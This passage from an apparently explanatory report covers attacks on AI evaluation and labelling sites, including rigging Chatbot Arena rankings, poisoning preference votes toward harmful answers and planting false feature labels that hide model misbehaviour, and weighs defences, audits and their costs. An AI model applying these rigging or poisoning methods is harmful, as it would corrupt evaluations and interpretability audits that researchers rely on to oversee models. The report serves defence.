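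They used about 1.7 million real votes and made no changes to the live site. The table shows some of their results. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The last column multiplies the number of interactions by $2.20, their estimate of the cost per action if the site accepted only new prompts.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions | Cost if every prompt must be new |
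|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,200 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 | $22,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $52,800 |

Without defences, the whole attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. The researchers express the total as:

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the model

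Requiring logins makes each account more expensive for an attacker, and rate limits force the attacker to use more accounts. If each account could make only 100 interactions, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts. At an assumed $1 each, they would add only $2,060 to the cost of the attack, so rate limits are a weak defense when accounts are cheap. Rejecting old prompts adds far more to the cost, because the attacker needs a separate program to recognize the model's answers to each new prompt. But a company promoting its own model could avoid most of that expense by putting a hidden mark in the model's answers.

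In the same month, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can change a chosen model's rank by voting in comparisons between other models, because the formula estimates all the scores together. Such a vote can, for example, lower a rival's score. With 20,000 votes, attackers who voted in every comparison raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for attackers who favoured it only when it appeared. Voting in every comparison still raised the model by five or six places when it never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

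*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 100,000 published votes on 55 models. False votes equal to a tenth of the data raised some models by up to 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same small gain in Arena's main text ranking, which has over 5 million votes, might take about 100,000.

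Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places without dishonest votes, by adding genuine comparisons on subjects where a model does well. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the extra prompts were all in Hungarian. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen rival could also raise a model by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

Checking voters' honesty can't prevent this, because every vote is honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group equal weight. TTS Arena avoids the problem by counting only votes on sentences taken unchanged from its own pool in its public ratings, but those ratings then don't reflect what users want to hear.

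### Detecting unusual voters

A site can also look for accounts whose votes don't resemble those of ordinary users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test that starts with the probability of each vote for an honest user. Multiplying these probabilities gives L, the probability of the account's whole record, and the test statistic is:

T = −2 ln(L)

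A record that would be unusual for an honest user has a high T. The site compares T with the values for simulated honest voters, and flags the account if fewer than 1 per cent of them have a T as high. Even if the model of honest voting is perfect, this rule flags about 1 per cent of honest users, or 10,000 out of a million.

The test caught attackers who voted at random when the chosen model was absent. It failed against attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases, because their votes looked normal. The researchers therefore tried adding a little noise to the public ranking, so that an attacker who copied it would repeat its errors and stand out. But adding enough noise to catch attackers reliably also made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

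Min and colleagues likewise found that anomaly detection works best against careless attackers. Suspending accounts that repeated the same choice 100 times in a row removed 80 per cent of the gain from one simple attack. In a more sophisticated attack, adding about 20 per cent normal votes lowered the detection rate to 20 per cent while reducing the attacker's gain by less than 15 per cent.

They also tried a filter that discarded any vote in which a model lost despite having more than a 70 per cent chance of winning under the existing scores. This reduced the attackers' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven, but it would also delete many honest votes. If a model truly wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with a rival, the filter removes the other 25 per cent, and the model appears to win every time.

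These tests look for people who favour particular models. Someone poisoning preference data might instead favour a kind of answer, such as the more harmful reply to questions about computer intrusion. Because the site chooses the models, those votes could be spread over many of them without an obvious favourite. To catch this attack, the site would have to compare votes by subject.

### What Arena has changed

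At the time of the January 2025 study, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking. It already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further bot checks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes:

- In September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- In January 2026 it applied its vote filters more consistently and began removing duplicate votes from its image-generation and video rankings. The rankings changed very little.
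- In March 2026 it limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Other members of its Discord chat community could previously vote too.
- In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. It had been doing this with 10 per cent of chats since March.

The May change may make rigging harder, because the site decides when to ask for a vote. It also exposed a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both in its calculations.

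Arena (2026) requires a login, through Google or email, to chat directly with a chosen model or to use images and video. Its list of features that need a login doesn't include ordinary text comparisons. An attacker can avoid having an account, but logged-in users get higher rate limits, so the attacker then has to work more slowly or from more connections.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the site publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. They can't look for suspicious accounts in the unreleased votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking, and a score based on votes cast before the model's public release is marked preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

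### Gold items

If a contributor gives false answers at random to a share f of tasks, the chance of catching at least one with g gold items, whose answers the organisers already know, is:

1 − (1 − f)^g

Ten gold items would have an 89 per cent chance of exposing someone who is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but only a 10 per cent chance of exposing someone who is wrong 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who lies only about computer intrusion would pass every gold item on other subjects. Organisers therefore need gold items on the subjects an attacker would target, and have to keep replacing them.

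Sybil accounts can help an attacker recognise the gold items used as tests. If the site sends each ordinary task to one person, any task that reaches two of the attacker's accounts is probably a gold item. The site can hide its gold items by also sending some ordinary tasks to several people.

A site could test volunteers who label features by showing them a feature with a deliberately false label and checking whether they reject it. Such gold items, whose correct answers the site already knows, are less suitable for preference labels, because honest people prefer different answers to many questions. A site can't use them when contributors write their own prompts, as Arena's visitors do.

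### Signed records, fixed versions and delays

A site can make its history difficult to alter unnoticed by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint. Each entry in a label's history could contain the old label, the new one, the date, the account responsible and the fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would change its fingerprint, which would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature on each entry would show which account's private key was used to approve the change.

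Signatures don't show that a label is true or that the key's owner is honest. Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, had the authority to sign its releases. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source repository, so people who reviewed only the repository couldn't have found that part. A label site could avoid this problem by letting anyone rebuild an export from its signed history and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the published export.

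In Bhatia and Dubey's scheme, a worker submits a fingerprint of the finished work before the platform chooses the reviewers, so the worker can't change the work after learning who will review it. The worker's collaborators could still be chosen as reviewers, but the worker couldn't adapt a label to suit a particular reviewer.

Fixed versions of the labels let an auditor state exactly which labels an audit used. If a site publishes only its latest labels, an attacker could change a label before an audit and restore it afterwards. Fixed versions also preserve mistakes, so users need the later corrections.

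The XZ Utils case is good evidence for delaying releases. When Freund found the backdoor, it had mainly reached test versions of Linux, because stable versions take longer to adopt new software. The delay helped because some people were already using the test versions.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which recommends many of the same measures. It advises organisations to record where data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no alterations, check digital fingerprints when they store or move data, sign approved revisions, and look for anomalies before training. The storage and transfer measures protect data after somebody has accepted it, so they would also preserve a false label that a volunteer had submitted under the normal rules.

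### How many labels would an audit have to check?

If a share p of labels is bad and an auditor checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The earlier example had five false labels in a collection of 1,000,000, so p is 0.000005. Checking 1,000 labels would give about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A 95 per cent chance would require checking about 450,000 different labels, which would take 7,500 hours at one minute each.

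The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false label they check. If they recognise a false label only half the time, the chance of success with 1,000 checks falls to about 0.25 per cent.

Auditors can find false labels more easily if they have a reason to suspect a particular account. Suppose an account wrote 100 labels and five are false. An auditor who checks 20 of them at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false label. An attacker can reduce this risk by spreading the five false labels over five accounts, which is another reason to make accounts hard to obtain.

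A more efficient audit starts from what the features do. The auditor collects texts that show dangerous behaviour, runs them through the model, and checks the label of every feature that activates. Suppose 200 texts activate 2,000 different features. If these include the five mislabelled ones, the auditor will reach all five in about 33 hours, at one minute per label. Checking 2,000 labels at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of reaching even one.

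This works only if the texts are trustworthy and cover the behaviour. If none of the 200 texts shows a model claiming to have run tests it never ran, the features for that behaviour may stay inactive, and the auditor would then never look at their labels. An attacker who helped choose the texts could leave such examples out.

### The cost of checking everything

Rescoring or replacing every label is expensive, but no longer out of reach. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The estimates per million features were:

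| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

These prices are out of date, and newer models have replaced both of the models in the table. The scoring prices also cover only five excerpts per feature. EleutherAI's full detection test used 70, which would multiply the cost by 14, to $1,750 per million features with GPT-4o mini. For a collection of 50 million labels, the size of Neuronpedia's, writing new labels would have cost about $8,000 and testing them about $87,500. Running the model to find the excerpts would have cost extra.

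Relabelling everything would therefore cost a site much less than testing everything thoroughly. It removes false labels that people wrote by hand, but it also removes good ones and repeats any problem in the probing dataset or the labelling model.

Targeted audits make even expensive tests affordable. At the 2024 price, simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $192 for the 2,000 features in the example, or about $2,700 with 70 excerpts per feature. The auditor could spend the remaining money on hard negatives and human readers.

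### What barriers cost honest contributors

A barrier helps only if it keeps out a larger share of fake accounts than of honest contributors. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest contributors and an attacker with 20 accounts, about 2 per cent of the total. If an identity check drives away 60 per cent of the honest contributors and leaves the attacker with two accounts, the attacker's share falls to 0.5 per cent. But volunteers have little reason to put up with inconvenience, and an attacker may have a strong one. If a long waiting period drives away 80 per cent of the honest contributors and none of the attacker's accounts, the attacker's share rises to 9 per cent.

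Barriers can also change which honest people take part. According to the January 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, users may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. People who must log in may avoid embarrassing or illegal subjects, which would leave gaps in the data that safety researchers need. Deposits favour people with money, and phone or passport checks exclude people who can't safely give those details to a foreign website.

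Signed histories are useful because nobody can quietly alter them, but this creates a further privacy problem if contributors later want their names removed. A site can reduce the problem by putting a random account number in the permanent history and keeping the matching name and email address in a separate file that it can delete. Deleting that file would make the account harder to investigate.

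Like Neuronpedia, Arena removes identifying details from the data it shares, which also makes it harder for outsiders to find fake accounts. A label site could let an independent auditor see these details without publishing them, as Wikipedia does for a few trusted volunteers.

A label site could accept suggestions from anonymous visitors, because it can test each label against the model before releasing it. It should apply stricter checks to people who can upload labels in bulk, change the labelling program or approve a release, and require a second person to confirm their changes. A site that collects preference data can allow less anonymity, because it has no comparable test for a vote.
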